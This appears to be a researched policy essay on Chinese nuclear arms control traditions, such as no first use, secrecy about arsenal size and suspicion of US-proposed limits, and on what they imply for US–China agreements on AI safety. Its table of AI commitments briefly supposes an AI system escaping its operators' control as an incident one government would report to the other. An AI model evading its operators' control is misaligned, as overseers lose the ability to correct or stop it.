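# Chinese thinking on arms control and the prospects for US–China commitments on AI safety

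## Terms, institutions and the kinds of AI commitment

China and the United States develop most of the world's leading AI systems. Their governments held their first official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that nuclear weapons should always stay under human control. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the two countries' leaders decided in May 2026 to open a new government dialogue on AI. In September they agreed to set up a channel for serious AI incidents, but none of these agreements limits the AI that either country may build.

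Chinese strategists come to AI commitments from nuclear arms control, where China has always been weaker than the United States. China has about six hundred warheads and may have a thousand by 2030, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026). The American stockpile is still several times larger. Many of the people in the AI talks come from the nuclear field, as does much of the vocabulary they use.

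### The vocabulary

Arms control is any agreed or reciprocal restraint on weapons or their use. It ranges from a bare promise to a treaty such as New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases.

Risk reduction measures, such as hotlines, lower the chance of an accidental war without limiting the weapons themselves. The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022) gives another example, de-targeting, which means that a state does not aim its missiles at any other state's territory in peacetime. The P5 are the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including China, which coordinated the first phase of work on the glossary. The glossary has no legal status, but Beijing has at least accepted its definitions as a common vocabulary.

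A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step meant to show that intentions are not hostile. The Middlebury Institute's examples include advance notice of military exercises. They also include hotlines, so the category overlaps with risk reduction. Li Bin, a physicist and arms control scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a Chinese case in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*. He says China showed American nuclear scientists around its weapons laboratory and test site in the early 1990s.

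Verification is the gathering of evidence on whether a party keeps its commitment. The P5 Working Group defines monitoring as the technical collection of data for this purpose, and an on-site inspection as one party's access to those of the other party's facilities that the agreement specifies.

A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear force would survive an attack for it to retaliate. China developed mobile land-based missiles and submarine-launched missiles to make its force harder to destroy.

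No first use is a pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. China has made that pledge since 1964 and officially calls the policy "self-defensive nuclear strategy", as Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* notes. For decades China also stored its warheads at central sites, away from the missiles, which made any launch slower and the warheads more vulnerable to attack. Mount (2024), in *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks*, interprets this as a costly signal of commitment to the pledge. He adds that the US government now believes China keeps part of its force at higher readiness, which would weaken the signal even though the pledge has not changed.

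Strategic stability has two meanings in China. Li and Lu Yin, a military scholar, use the narrow one, a situation in which states have little incentive to launch a nuclear attack or engage in an arms race. The University of Illinois' *Some Nuclear War Terms and Definitions* divides this into crisis stability, where neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, and arms race stability, where neither gains by deploying more weapons. Two countries are close to crisis stability if neither can find the other's submarines. The wide meaning, which Li associates with Men Honghua of Tongji University, covers the whole relationship between states, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. Li reports that the wide meaning is more influential among international relations scholars and practising diplomats, and suggests it may be why nuclear dialogues with Chinese experts often include general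 topics. China could therefore respond to an American proposal about AI and "strategic stability" by raising trade or Taiwan.

The Chinese word *anquan* can also cause confusion because it means both "safety" (from accidents) and "security" (from attacks). Li and Zhao (2016), in *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, point out that the two cannot always be separated, since a natural disaster may cause a food shortage, which may then lead to armed conflict. A Chinese text on "AI safety" may therefore be about a model that malfunctions, an attacker who misuses one, or both.

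### Who shapes and voices Chinese views

The party leadership makes the decisions, and on military matters it acts through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The commission updates the "military strategic guidelines", which are China's actual military strategy. It has not published them in recent years, so outsiders rely on documents and people at least one step removed from the decisions.

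Foreign governments deal mostly with the Department of Arms Control in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which is in charge of treaty negotiations and also handles non-proliferation and export control. The ministry lists its AI positions under the same department, on a page titled *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, and the department's director general, Sun Xiaobo, spoke at a meeting in August 2026 as the ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs. The department that responds to American proposals on warheads therefore also has a large part in responding to proposals on AI, and may respond to both out of the same habits.

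The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has two leading institutes for strategy, the Academy of Military Sciences and the National Defense University. Some of their scholars also work with the government and meet foreigners. For example, Lu Yin was both a colonel at the university and a consultant to the defence ministry's foreign affairs office in 2016. Li names the PLA's Equipment Development Department as another important source of expertise for the nuclear dialogues. In September 2018 the United States sanctioned that department over arms purchases from Russia and imposed visa bans on its leaders. Li counts this among the obstacles Washington has placed in the way of talks.

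Technical expertise comes from the nuclear weapons laboratories. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the warheads, has a centre for strategic studies with its own arms control division. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Arms Control in China Today* describes how one of the academy's institutes, the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, drew up the agenda of an international arms control conference in Hangzhou.

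Other bodies around these institutions write and talk more freely. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association brings together specialists from different institutions. Lu was a member, and the deputy director of its secretariat came from the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) has an institute for security and arms control. Foreign analysts generally describe CICIR as affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has held fourteen rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. Jiang (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, writes about the links between AI, cyberattacks and nuclear risk.

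Some Chinese professors have considerable experience inside the state that their titles don't show. Li directed the arms control division of the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics and joined China's delegation to the test ban negotiations in 1996. Wu Riqiang of Renmin University spent six years designing missiles. Scholars with this kind of experience are better informed, but that does not mean they speak for the government.

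### What each kind of text can prove

White papers carry the most authority. The latest on this subject, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), sets out the government's own position, and foreign negotiators can quote it to their Chinese counterparts. It is also meant to persuade. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* finds that the government tries hard in the text to reconcile its growing arsenal with a picture of China as responsibly pursuing arms control. White papers are therefore good evidence of what Beijing will say, but not of what it is building.

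Military textbooks are closer to how officers think. The best known is the *Science of Military Strategy*, which both PLA institutes have published in rival editions. *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, by Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University, compares the 2017 and 2020 revisions from China's own National Defense University. Wuthnow, writing in China Brief, describes the book as teaching material for commanders at senior colonel level and above. It is not doctrine, but its writers probably had access to classified papers, including the strategic guidelines. Changes between editions can therefore show what the PLA's teachers think officers now need to know. Air University, the US Air Force's school, cautions that the series is "not a bible of Chinese strategic thinking". The 2020 revision came out two years before ChatGPT, so it provides very little evidence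 of PLA thinking on frontier AI.

A think-tank article is mainly evidence that its author could publish the argument. It deserves more weight when the author advises a minis­try or when analysts at several institutions make the same point independently, and less when it is published only in English for foreign readers. Open disagreement is also informative. For example, the two readings of strategic stability show that Chinese specialists have no single position on a concept central to nuclear talks.

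Remarks in Track II dialogues, the unofficial talks between academics, former officials and other private experts, need the most careful interpretation. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials also join in a private capacity. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, records that Chinese experts resisted American calls for official talks and transparency. They argued that a small arsenal deters only if it stays opaque, and that the United States and Russia should reduce their arsenals first. Track II remarks are most useful as evidence when, like these, they match the government's public position and give reasons for it. A remark that departs from that position may be a trial balloon or one person's opinion.

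Agreement between Chinese and American experts may also have no effect on policy. According to Jiang, experts from the two countries jointly called for attention to the danger that cyberattacks pose to nuclear systems, but the policies that came out of US–China relations did not reflect this. Li also reports a Chinese interpretation that the US experts who attend nuclear dialogues often favour strategic stability but cannot stop their government from deploying weapons that undermine it.

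### Six kinds of AI commitment

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the set changes within months. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. People who think about limits on AI are drawn to compute because chips are physical, expensive and countable, while a finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

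Two governments that want to restrain AI, or reassure each other about it, can choose from six main kinds of commitment. The table lists them roughly from lightest to heaviest.

| Commitment | Example | What it limits | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of principle | Humans will decide on any use of nuclear weapons | Little, since each state judges its own conduct | Nothing beyond the statement |
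| Notification of incidents | One government warns the other that an AI system has escaped its operators' control | Only the freedom to stay silent | That a failure happened, and perhaps why |
| Exchange of testing methods | Experts compare ways to test whether a model helps its user make a pathogen | Nothing | What each side tests for, and some hint of what its models can do |
| Ban on named uses | No AI-driven cyberattacks on nuclear command systems | The named acts | Little, unless the parties add verification |
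| Ceiling on, or pause in, training | No training run above an agreed amount of compute | Development itself | Where the large data centres are and how developers use them, if the other side is to believe the promise |
| Inspection | Foreign experts check chips and records at a data centre | Little by itself; it makes breaches of other commitments harder to hide | The most, possibly including commercial and military secrets |

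Commitments do not rank in exactly the same order on the two scales. A ban can bind a state tightly but disclose almost nothing, so the other side may not trust it. Exchanging test methods restricts nobody, but a laboratory that explains how it looks for a dangerous capability may reveal that it has found one. Inspection comes last because its main use is to check a ban or a ceiling, so a state that accepts inspection usually accepts the limit too. Technical design can reduce what inspection discloses. The P5 Working Group defines an "information barrier" as technology or procedures that let inspectors take the measurement they need while keeping unrelated secrets from them.

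Recent Chinese proposals fall in the upper part of the table. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, asks for better communication about major AI incidents, joint discussion of safety testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber operations. Xiao's list doesn't include a ceiling on training or inspections. Sun Chenghao, also of the centre, wants other nuclear powers to adopt the principle of human control, but considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and prefers to look for narrower red lines. Jiang's proposals extend to bans. The summary of his brief in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, published by APLN, an Asia-Pacific network on nuclear policy, recommends that the two leaders reaffirm human control and that their governments explore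 commitments to refrain from certain acts.

This pattern is familiar from the nuclear field. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) contrasts China's preference for broad declarations, rules of behaviour and self-restraint with the American preference for numerical limits, detailed verification and openness about operations. It is unclear whether Washington would want numerical limits and inspectors for American AI laboratories, since its preference developed around weapons that governments own, and private companies build most frontier AI.

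## Arms control as the weaker nuclear power sees it

American participants in nuclear dialogues often ask why China is so reluctant to discuss measures against accidental war when the Soviet Union agreed to many of them. Wu Riqiang, a former missile designer who now teaches at Tsinghua, answers in *Keeping Pace with the Times* (*International Security*, 2025) that the Americans are generalizing from their relationship with the Soviet Union. He argues that classical arms control theory grew out of that relationship, and that China, as the weaker party in an unequal one, developed its own tradition.

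The classical theory starts from two states that can each do the other enormous damage. In a shorter version of his argument, *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025), Wu follows the American scholar Thomas Schelling in identifying the main danger as "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Even if neither government wants a war, each has a reason to strike first if it suspects that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same reason. They can both gain by showing that no attack is coming, which is why Washington and Moscow set up hotlines, opened risk reduction centres in their capitals and notified each other of missile launches.

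For decades, by contrast, China had too few missiles to threaten the American arsenal with a surprise attack, but had good reason to fear one itself. Reassuring Washington would have done little to make China safer. According to Wu, Beijing instead sought to protect its military modernisation, put the ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance, and remained highly secretive.

### From the test ban to the bomb

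Wu traces this tradition to threats that China faced before it had nuclear weapons. American nuclear threats during the Korean War led Chinese leaders to decide in January 1955 to build a bomb, and the United States made further threats in the two Taiwan Strait crises of that decade.

In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They tried and failed to get China to join. China was a year away from its first test, while the three sponsors had already carried out hundreds and could continue underground. Wu says they wanted China in the treaty to stop it from developing nuclear weapons. The treaty was also meant to reduce radioactive fallout, which benefited people in every country, but the attempt to stop China's weapons program was what mattered to Beijing.

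China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and issued a statement the same day. In it, the government called the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty a "big fraud" meant to consolidate the nuclear monopoly of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union (quoted in Rust 2025, *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*). It presented China's bomb as a response to American "nuclear blackmail and nuclear threats" and promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

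This led Chinese officials to expect that the nuclear superpowers would test as much as they needed and then write rules to stop everyone else. Wu thinks later negotiations reinforced this expectation, up to the comprehensive test ban that China signed in 1996 after 45 tests to America's 1,050. The suspicion is still common among scholars who favour talks. Jiang (2026), for example, writes that the two superpowers built the nuclear order "to safeguard their hegemonic status while averting global catastrophe".

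China repeated its no-first-use pledge during the border crisis of 1969, when its leaders believed that the Soviet Union was planning a strike on their nuclear bases. Liu Chong, a contributor to the volume by Li and Zhao, quotes the government's statement of 7 October that year, which restated the pledge and threatened that seven hundred million people would rise up in a "revolutionary war". The government relied on the size of its population because it had very few nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

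China's no-first-use pledge makes a second-strike capability especially important. It also affects how much information Beijing thinks it owes other countries. The government calls its nuclear strategy and unconditional pledge "the most practical measure of transparency" in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a Ministry of Foreign Affairs report for the treaty's review conference. On this view, China has already disclosed its intentions, which matter most, and has less need to publish figures on its arsenal.

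American officials have reasons to want more than a no-first-use pledge, partly because a government can abandon a pledge in a day but needs years to build or dismantle an arsenal. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that Chinese officials have said in private that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces. The Pentagon also thinks Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened Communist Party rule. Kristensen and colleagues still find little evidence that the government has departed from the policy.

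### Why openness costs a small arsenal more

China acquired long-range nuclear weapons in the 1980s but kept very few. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* describes the force as arguably highly vulnerable and notes that China modernised it slowly for more than three decades. In a Brookings essay, Li Bin explains how such a force could deter an adversary.

An attacker that wants to avoid retaliation has to destroy nearly every weapon, and it cannot know when it has found them all if it does not know how many there are. China therefore kept the number secret, which Li calls "quantitative ambiguity". This secrecy made an attacker less confident of success, though it did not protect any particular missile. In an earlier article, Wu cautioned that "in order to deter, the uncertainty must be high enough".

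In 2020 Fu Cong, then head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, said that China needed "a certain degree of ambiguity" about the size of its nuclear arsenal, especially while the United States was hostile and had some 6,000 warheads (quoted in Lo, *American hostility means China can't come clean on its nuclear arsenal*).

As American detection improved, China could no longer protect its arsenal just by keeping the number of weapons secret. Its mobile and submarine-launched missiles meant that an attacker had to look for weapons that moved. Li says the United States responded by strengthening its ability to detect Chinese submarines in the South China Sea and the Pacific, and is trying to monitor mobile missiles from space. American strategists call such efforts "damage limitation" because they would reduce the harm an enemy could do by retaliating.

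Missile defence worries Chinese experts most. A small number of interceptors could not stop a full-scale attack, but after an American first strike they would face only the few Chinese missiles left. Washington has long said that its homeland defences are not directed at China. According to Li, his colleague Guo Xiaobing of CICIR sees the planned Golden Dome system as the first that the United States has publicly aimed at peer or near-peer competitors.

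This example shows how these steps combine, using illustrative numbers because nobody can know the real ones before a war. Suppose a country has 200 warheads, all able to reach the attacker. The attacker finds and destroys 80 per cent of them if the country discloses nothing, and 95 per cent if it declares how many it has and where it keeps them. The attacker also has 30 interceptors, each of which stops one warhead. The table compares this country with one that has 4,000 warheads.

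| Warheads | Disclosure | Share destroyed | Survivors | Left after 30 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | No | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| 200 | Yes | 95% | 10 | 0 |
| 4,000 | No | 80% | 800 | 770 |
| 4,000 | Yes | 95% | 200 | 170 |

Openness leads to the loss of 600 warheads for the larger country and 10 for the smaller one, but the larger country can still destroy the attacker's cities, while the smaller one can no longer retaliate at all. Without the interceptors, the smaller country would still have 10 warheads left, which might be enough to deter an attack. Missile defence therefore makes disclosure much more dangerous for a country with a small arsenal.

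Even knowing only the total number of warheads helps an attacker. Suppose a country has 200 warheads, and an attacker destroys 190 of them and can intercept up to 30 more. If the attacker knows the total, it can expect its interceptors to stop the remaining 10. If it thinks the total may have been 300, it has to plan for the possibility that 110 are left and 80 get through.

These results depend on the assumptions. If disclosure raised the share destroyed only from 70 to 80 per cent, 10 warheads would still get through. Kristensen and colleagues think even a large nuclear power could not prevent all retaliation, because China can disperse its launchers in tunnels across vast mountainous areas. If they are right, China could publish its total at less risk than Fu suggested. However, a few surviving missiles may not reassure Chinese planners who expect them to face interceptors. China's arsenal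 also used to be much smaller than the example assumes. The Arms Control Association's *How U.S. Strategic Policy Is Changing China's Nuclear Plans*, which draws on more than sixty interviews in China in 2002, put the number of Chinese intercontinental missiles able to hit the United States at only two dozen. Destroying 80 per cent of those would have left about five.

China wanted secrecy to keep its adversaries uncertain, but it also led American analysts to repeatedly overestimate China's arsenal. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that China had between 150 and 360 warheads and projected more than 800 by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's count for that year was in the low 200s. Independent researchers had trouble too. The Federation of American Scientists once reported that the stockpile, at some 200 warheads, seemed to be half as large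 as previously thought. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2025) finds that opacity leads to worst-case assumptions about the present build-up as well. If the United States plans for the worst case, it is likely to acquire more of the forces that China fears.

The same reasoning applies to AI only where disclosure gives a rival a way to do damage. American officials might use a list of Chinese data centres to decide which chips to block, or which sites to target in a war. A description of how a Chinese laboratory tests its models for dangerous abilities would not help them do either, unless it also revealed what the models can do.

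### Two schools and their agendas

Chinese experts who share this history still disagree about how to begin talks. Li attributes the disagreement to the two meanings of strategic stability, one comprehensive and one narrow.

A delegation that takes the comprehensive view will want to discuss the relationship first. Tong Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, reports that Chinese officials have said increasingly clearly that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before they take on nuclear issues. At the 2023 government talks on arms control, according to Rust, the United States wanted to "manage competition" and reduce nuclear risks, while China stressed cooperation over competition.

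Liu gives a theoretical reason for this order. He argues that the danger of an arms race between China and the United States comes from their lack of trust and the security structure of the Asia-Pacific, rather than from how their nuclear forces compare. Writing a decade ago, he also expected trade to restrain both sides, since a crisis would hurt exporters in Guangdong and aircraft manufacturers in Seattle. By this reasoning, American alliances and trade belong in a conversation about nuclear war, though an American negotiator may see raising them as a way to avoid the subject.

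The narrow school has a shorter agenda. Its members want to know what the United States intends to do about missile defence and damage limitation, and whether it accepts that China can retaliate. They also discuss cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, on which Li thinks the two countries have already had constructive exchanges. Li believes that unequal arsenals can be stable as long as the stronger side stops trying to escape retaliation. Chinese experts have asked Washington for decades to acknowledge this condition, called "mutual vulnerability".

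Washington has resisted, partly because of the "stability–instability paradox", the idea that if neither side can win a nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a smaller one. Some American experts fear that China would become bolder around Taiwan or Japan if it were confident that nuclear escalation was unlikely. Liu replies that China keeps nuclear weapons apart from conventional conflicts and has no motive to threaten their use. He argues instead that the United States, if it were losing a conventional war, might be tempted to use its nuclear superiority to force China to back down, so China would need to be able to do more damage than usual to deter it. This argument justifies a larger Chinese arsenal without any change in declared policy.

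Either agenda can block talks. Under the comprehensive one, any quarrel about trade or Taiwan gives Beijing a reason to stop discussing nuclear risk. The narrow one requires an admission that American governments have been unwilling to make, and sometimes they have not wanted to discuss strategic stability at all. Li recalls that after 2001 the Bush administration asked the organisers of an unofficial US–China arms control conference to take it off the programme, which left subjects such as non-proliferation. In its 2026 report to the treaty conference, the Chinese government draws on both schools. It calls on nuclear powers to respect each other's security concerns and give up zero-sum thinking, and in the same passage tells them to stop deploying global missile defences.

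### What a larger arsenal may change

China is no longer as weak as it was when this tradition formed. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it had about 620 warheads in July 2026, while Wu puts the 2015 figure at around 260. Since 2020 China has also been building 320 silos for solid-fuel intercontinental missiles in its northern deserts. The Pentagon reported slower warhead production through 2024 and no longer repeats its earlier projection of about 1,500 warheads by 2035. Even the thousand expected by 2030 would be only about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

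The estimate of 620 warheads is less certain than it looks. Kristensen and colleagues reach the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, and they cannot confirm that those silos are in use. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of them with missiles, and SIPRI puts the number in the hundreds, but commercial satellite images have shown no widespread loading. Quantitative ambiguity thus remains even though the silos are visible from space. An attacker who does not know which of the 320 silos contain missiles has to target all of them.

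A larger arsenal does make openness less risky. With the illustrative shares above, a country that disclosed everything would have 31 of its 620 warheads left, and one would get past the 30 interceptors. With 1,000 warheads, it would have 50 left, and 20 would get through. But if the attacker doubled its interceptors to 60, none would. The benefit of a larger arsenal therefore depends on what the other side builds in the meantime.

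Wu believes China's attitude can change as its forces become more secure. He distinguishes arms control that limits capabilities, as New START did until it expired in February 2026, from measures that reduce risk, such as launch notifications. He considers limits unrealistic for now because China is still far behind. On risk reduction, he hopes for "nuclear learning", in which Beijing stops seeing arms control mainly as a way to restrain China and comes to see preventing nuclear war as a shared interest. In an earlier Chinese article, translated as *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, he urged Beijing to learn from the US–Soviet experience of regular dialogue and transparency.

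In his own summary, Wu writes that China "needs to" change its beliefs, but that its strategists are unlikely to do so until they believe their forces can survive a first strike. He also asks the United States to show restraint in both offensive and defensive weapons and to accept mutual vulnerability, but he sees American policy moving in the opposite direction, towards more deployed warheads and Golden Dome. Some readers state his argument more confidently than he does. Rust takes him to say that expansion will force China to adopt a new approach, and the Union of Concerned Scientists describes him as arguing that a "new era" might be near.

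How China may operate its new forces is a further reason to expect some change. The Pentagon thinks China intends to move towards "early warning counterstrike", which means launching its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. China probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025. In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion that was told an enemy strike was five minutes away launched on the spot. Kristensen and colleagues caution that this does not prove a formal shift, and they think nearly all Chinese warheads are still stored away from the launchers. If China does adopt such a posture, it will have to worry about false alarms much as Washington and Moscow did, and so would have its own use for hotlines and launch notices.

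Michael Clarke (2025), of the Australia-China Relations Institute in Sydney, draws a less hopeful conclusion from the same tradition, suggesting that Beijing may consider arms control with the United States only once it has reached at least parity. His evidence includes China's white paper of November 2025, which claims that nuclear states differ so much that no risk reduction measures can be "universally applied". Similarly, Fu said in 2020 that China would join the United States and Russia in limitation talks only if Washington committed to reducing its arsenal to a level similar to China's.

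Fu was talking about limits on arsenals, however, where Clarke's reading is most convincing. The 2026 report again rejects three-way disarmament talks as neither fair nor realistic while China's force is "nowhere near" the other two. China has acted differently on risk reduction. In September 2024 it notified the United States, France and other countries before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific, though its arsenal was a small fraction of the American one. The step was limited, since China did not notify Japan or the Philippines, but it shows that Beijing does not need parity before giving Washington a warning.

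There is also little sign so far that China is building towards parity. Its existing stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium might support about 1,000 warheads, according to Kristensen and colleagues, but it would have to produce more material to add over 1,000 more by 2035. Two fast-breeder reactors in Fujian could by some estimates yield more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. China insists that they are civilian, and some experts point out that they are a very inefficient way to make weapons material. But China has not reported its separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017, which weakens its case. Large-scale production of plutonium for weapons would be much stronger evidence for Clarke's reading than the silos are.

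China signed a launch notification agreement with Russia in 2009 and extended it in 2020, though Russia had far more warheads both times. Neither a secure force nor parity explains this. The obvious difference from the US case is political, which supports Zhao's account of what Chinese officials want first. Zhao (2020) also identifies a weakness in the idea of nuclear learning. China's arms control experts are scattered and lack a strong voice, so support from the top leadership, especially Xi, is key to any progress. Jiang now calls for bilateral dialogues on nuclear transparency, but Jiang and Wu may persuade their colleagues without persuading the leaders who make the decisions.

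Wu's forecast fits the evidence on risk reduction better than the expectation that Beijing will wait for parity, but it is hard to test. He reports that China's nuclear establishment still worries that its arsenal may not survive the weapons and defences the United States is developing. Since the United States will always be developing new ones, Chinese planners could cite the same worry at 1,000 warheads or at 2,000. A standing agreement with Washington on launch notices, like the one China has with Moscow, would be a good early sign that he is right.

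## Why China suspects that limits preserve a rival's advantage

Beijing has given Washington notice of a missile test, but it has never agreed with Washington to limit its nuclear arsenal. Many Chinese strategists suspect that the United States proposes such limits to stay ahead. *Hardening Chinese Realpolitik in the 21st Century*, a peer-reviewed article by the Norwegian researchers Hiim and Trøan (2021) in the *Journal of Contemporary China*, studies how this suspicion developed. It covers what Chinese strategists and analysts wrote about arms control over about a decade, from Barack Obama's first term to the start of Joe Biden's. Its sources include a PLA textbook and the army's newspaper.

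*China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) finds that Chinese suspicion of arms control was there from the start and then hardened. It reports that many Chinese strategists see American calls for arms control as a trap, meant to lock in US nuclear superiority, weaken China's deterrent and claim the moral high ground. Chinese leaders were polite about Obama's vision of a world without nuclear weapons, but Chinese observers called it "hollow talk" because the United States was modernising its own weapons at the time.

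Attitudes in China hardened under Donald Trump. Chinese analysts concluded from his administration's 2018 nuclear policy review that the United States would use nuclear weapons more readily. They thought Washington was putting low-yield warheads back on submarine missiles partly to offset China's growing conventional forces. In 2021 they welcomed Biden's extension of New START but expected him to use arms control to claim "moral supremacy" while still seeking superiority.

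This finding is based on published writing, which may exaggerate how widely Chinese experts hold the view, because an analyst whose government is publicly sceptical takes little risk by being even more sceptical. American policy also changed during the decade, and Chinese writers' views may have hardened in response. If so, a different American policy could soften them again.

### "Arms control struggle"

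The 2013 edition of the textbook *Science of Military Strategy* describes arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers try to protect their advantages. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China's Nuclear Weapons Strategy* (2015) attributes the textbook to 35 military scholars.

The word "struggle" sounds more hostile in English than it does in a PLA textbook. The same scholars called China's whole nuclear rivalry with other powers a "nuclear struggle", and Chinese officers use the word for almost any contest with an adversary, including those short of war. An officer taught that arms control is a struggle learns to expect the other side to seek an advantage in the talks, but not necessarily to avoid them.

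The scholars also saw some benefit in arms control, as long as only other countries accepted limits. According to Hiim and Trøan, the scholars recognised that agreements between Washington and Moscow could help China by making nuclear war less likely and holding down military spending, but worried that a revival of arms control would put pressure on China to join. The Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, explains that negotiations could have kept China from reaching its goals for modernising its forces. The scholars thought China's nuclear security had recently become more complicated, and the first reason they gave was American missile defence.

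It is hard to tell from later textbooks whether the PLA still teaches this view. The 2013 edition came from the Academy of Military Sciences, as China Brief notes, and the 2020 one from the rival National Defense University, so any difference in wording may reflect differences between the two faculties. The general vocabulary has certainly survived. According to the 2020 postscript, the university revised the book partly to explain the rules of "military struggle in the new era".

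Chinese analysts' writing about particular American decisions is better evidence that the idea outlived the 2013 edition. When the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, Ling Shengli of China Foreign Affairs University wrote in *PLA Daily* that the withdrawal was "entirely logical". He argued that Washington keeps only the treaties that serve its interests. Ling is a civilian, but the army printed his argument in its own newspaper.

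### Four questions about any proposal

Chinese objections to American proposals mostly fall under four questions:

- Who leads in whatever the agreement would limit?
- What does the agreement leave out?
- Who writes the rules, and who can walk away from them?
- Who gets the blame if the talks fail?

The Trump administration's demand for three-way nuclear talks in 2019 and 2020 did badly on all of these counts. New START was due to expire in February 2021, and the administration wanted to bring China into a broader agreement with the United States and Russia rather than simply extend the treaty.

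The United States had roughly eighteen times as many warheads as China. Hiim and Trøan put the totals at the time at about 3,800 for the United States, nearly 4,500 for Russia and the "low 200s" for China. Beijing officially gave this gap as its reason for refusing. *China and Nuclear Arms Control* (Savelyev, 2020), a Russian analysis, reports that China considered its arsenal too small to compare with the other two and urged Washington and Moscow to continue disarming by themselves.

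American officials were more worried about where China's arsenal was heading. The Pentagon thought the Chinese stockpile might double within a decade. It has since roughly tripled, so Washington was right about the buildup and, if anything, underestimated its speed.

China was ahead, however, in ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The INF Treaty had banned American and Soviet missiles of this kind, but China never joined and built many of them. IISS's *Post-INF Arms Control in the Asia-Pacific* (2020) describes how American strategists wanted to close this "missile gap" in Asia. Beijing was as unwilling to limit these missiles as the warheads in which it lagged, so being behind cannot be its only reason for refusing limits.

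Chinese strategists also worry about American weapons that a treaty on warheads would not cover, above all missile defence. They took the Trump administration's 2019 missile defence review as a sign that Washington wanted "absolute security". They are also concerned about American superiority in space and about precise conventional missiles, which could destroy Chinese launchers. Hiim and Trøan think these concerns make an agreement limited to nuclear weapons almost impossible.

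The United States could raise the same objection to some Chinese proposals, since both governments tend to propose limits in areas where the other is stronger. In its 2025 white paper, China asks for a legally binding treaty on weapons in outer space, where Chinese analysts say the United States is ahead. It also wants the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals to make "drastic and substantive reductions" but proposes no limit for its own arsenal.

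China would have entered the three-way talks as a newcomer to counting rules and inspection procedures that Washington and Moscow had developed over decades. But staying out leaves those two to write the next rules as well.

Chinese writers cite American withdrawals from arms control treaties as evidence of bad faith. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet missile defences. China was not a party, but it benefited because the treaty restricted the interceptors its planners feared. The United States left the treaty in 2002 to build defences against countries such as North Korea. In 2019 it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, saying that Russia had broken it with a new missile, the 9M729. Chinese officials called the accusation a pretext and said Washington wanted to deploy new missiles in Europe and Asia. American plans to put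 such missiles in Asia made this explanation more plausible, but they do not show that the accusation was false.

This complaint has become more prominent in official Chinese texts. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda* compares the white papers of 1995, 2005 and 2025 and finds that the government repeatedly blames "unilateral withdrawals" only in the 2025 paper.

The withdrawals are weaker evidence of bad faith than Chinese writers suggest. Both treaties allowed a party to leave after giving notice, and the United States stayed in each for about thirty years. Russia has also stepped back from its commitments, suspending its participation in New START in 2023. But China has reason to be cautious even without proof of bad faith. If it stopped building for ten years in return for an American limit and the United States then left, the United States would still have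 its larger arsenal and China would have lost ten years of building.

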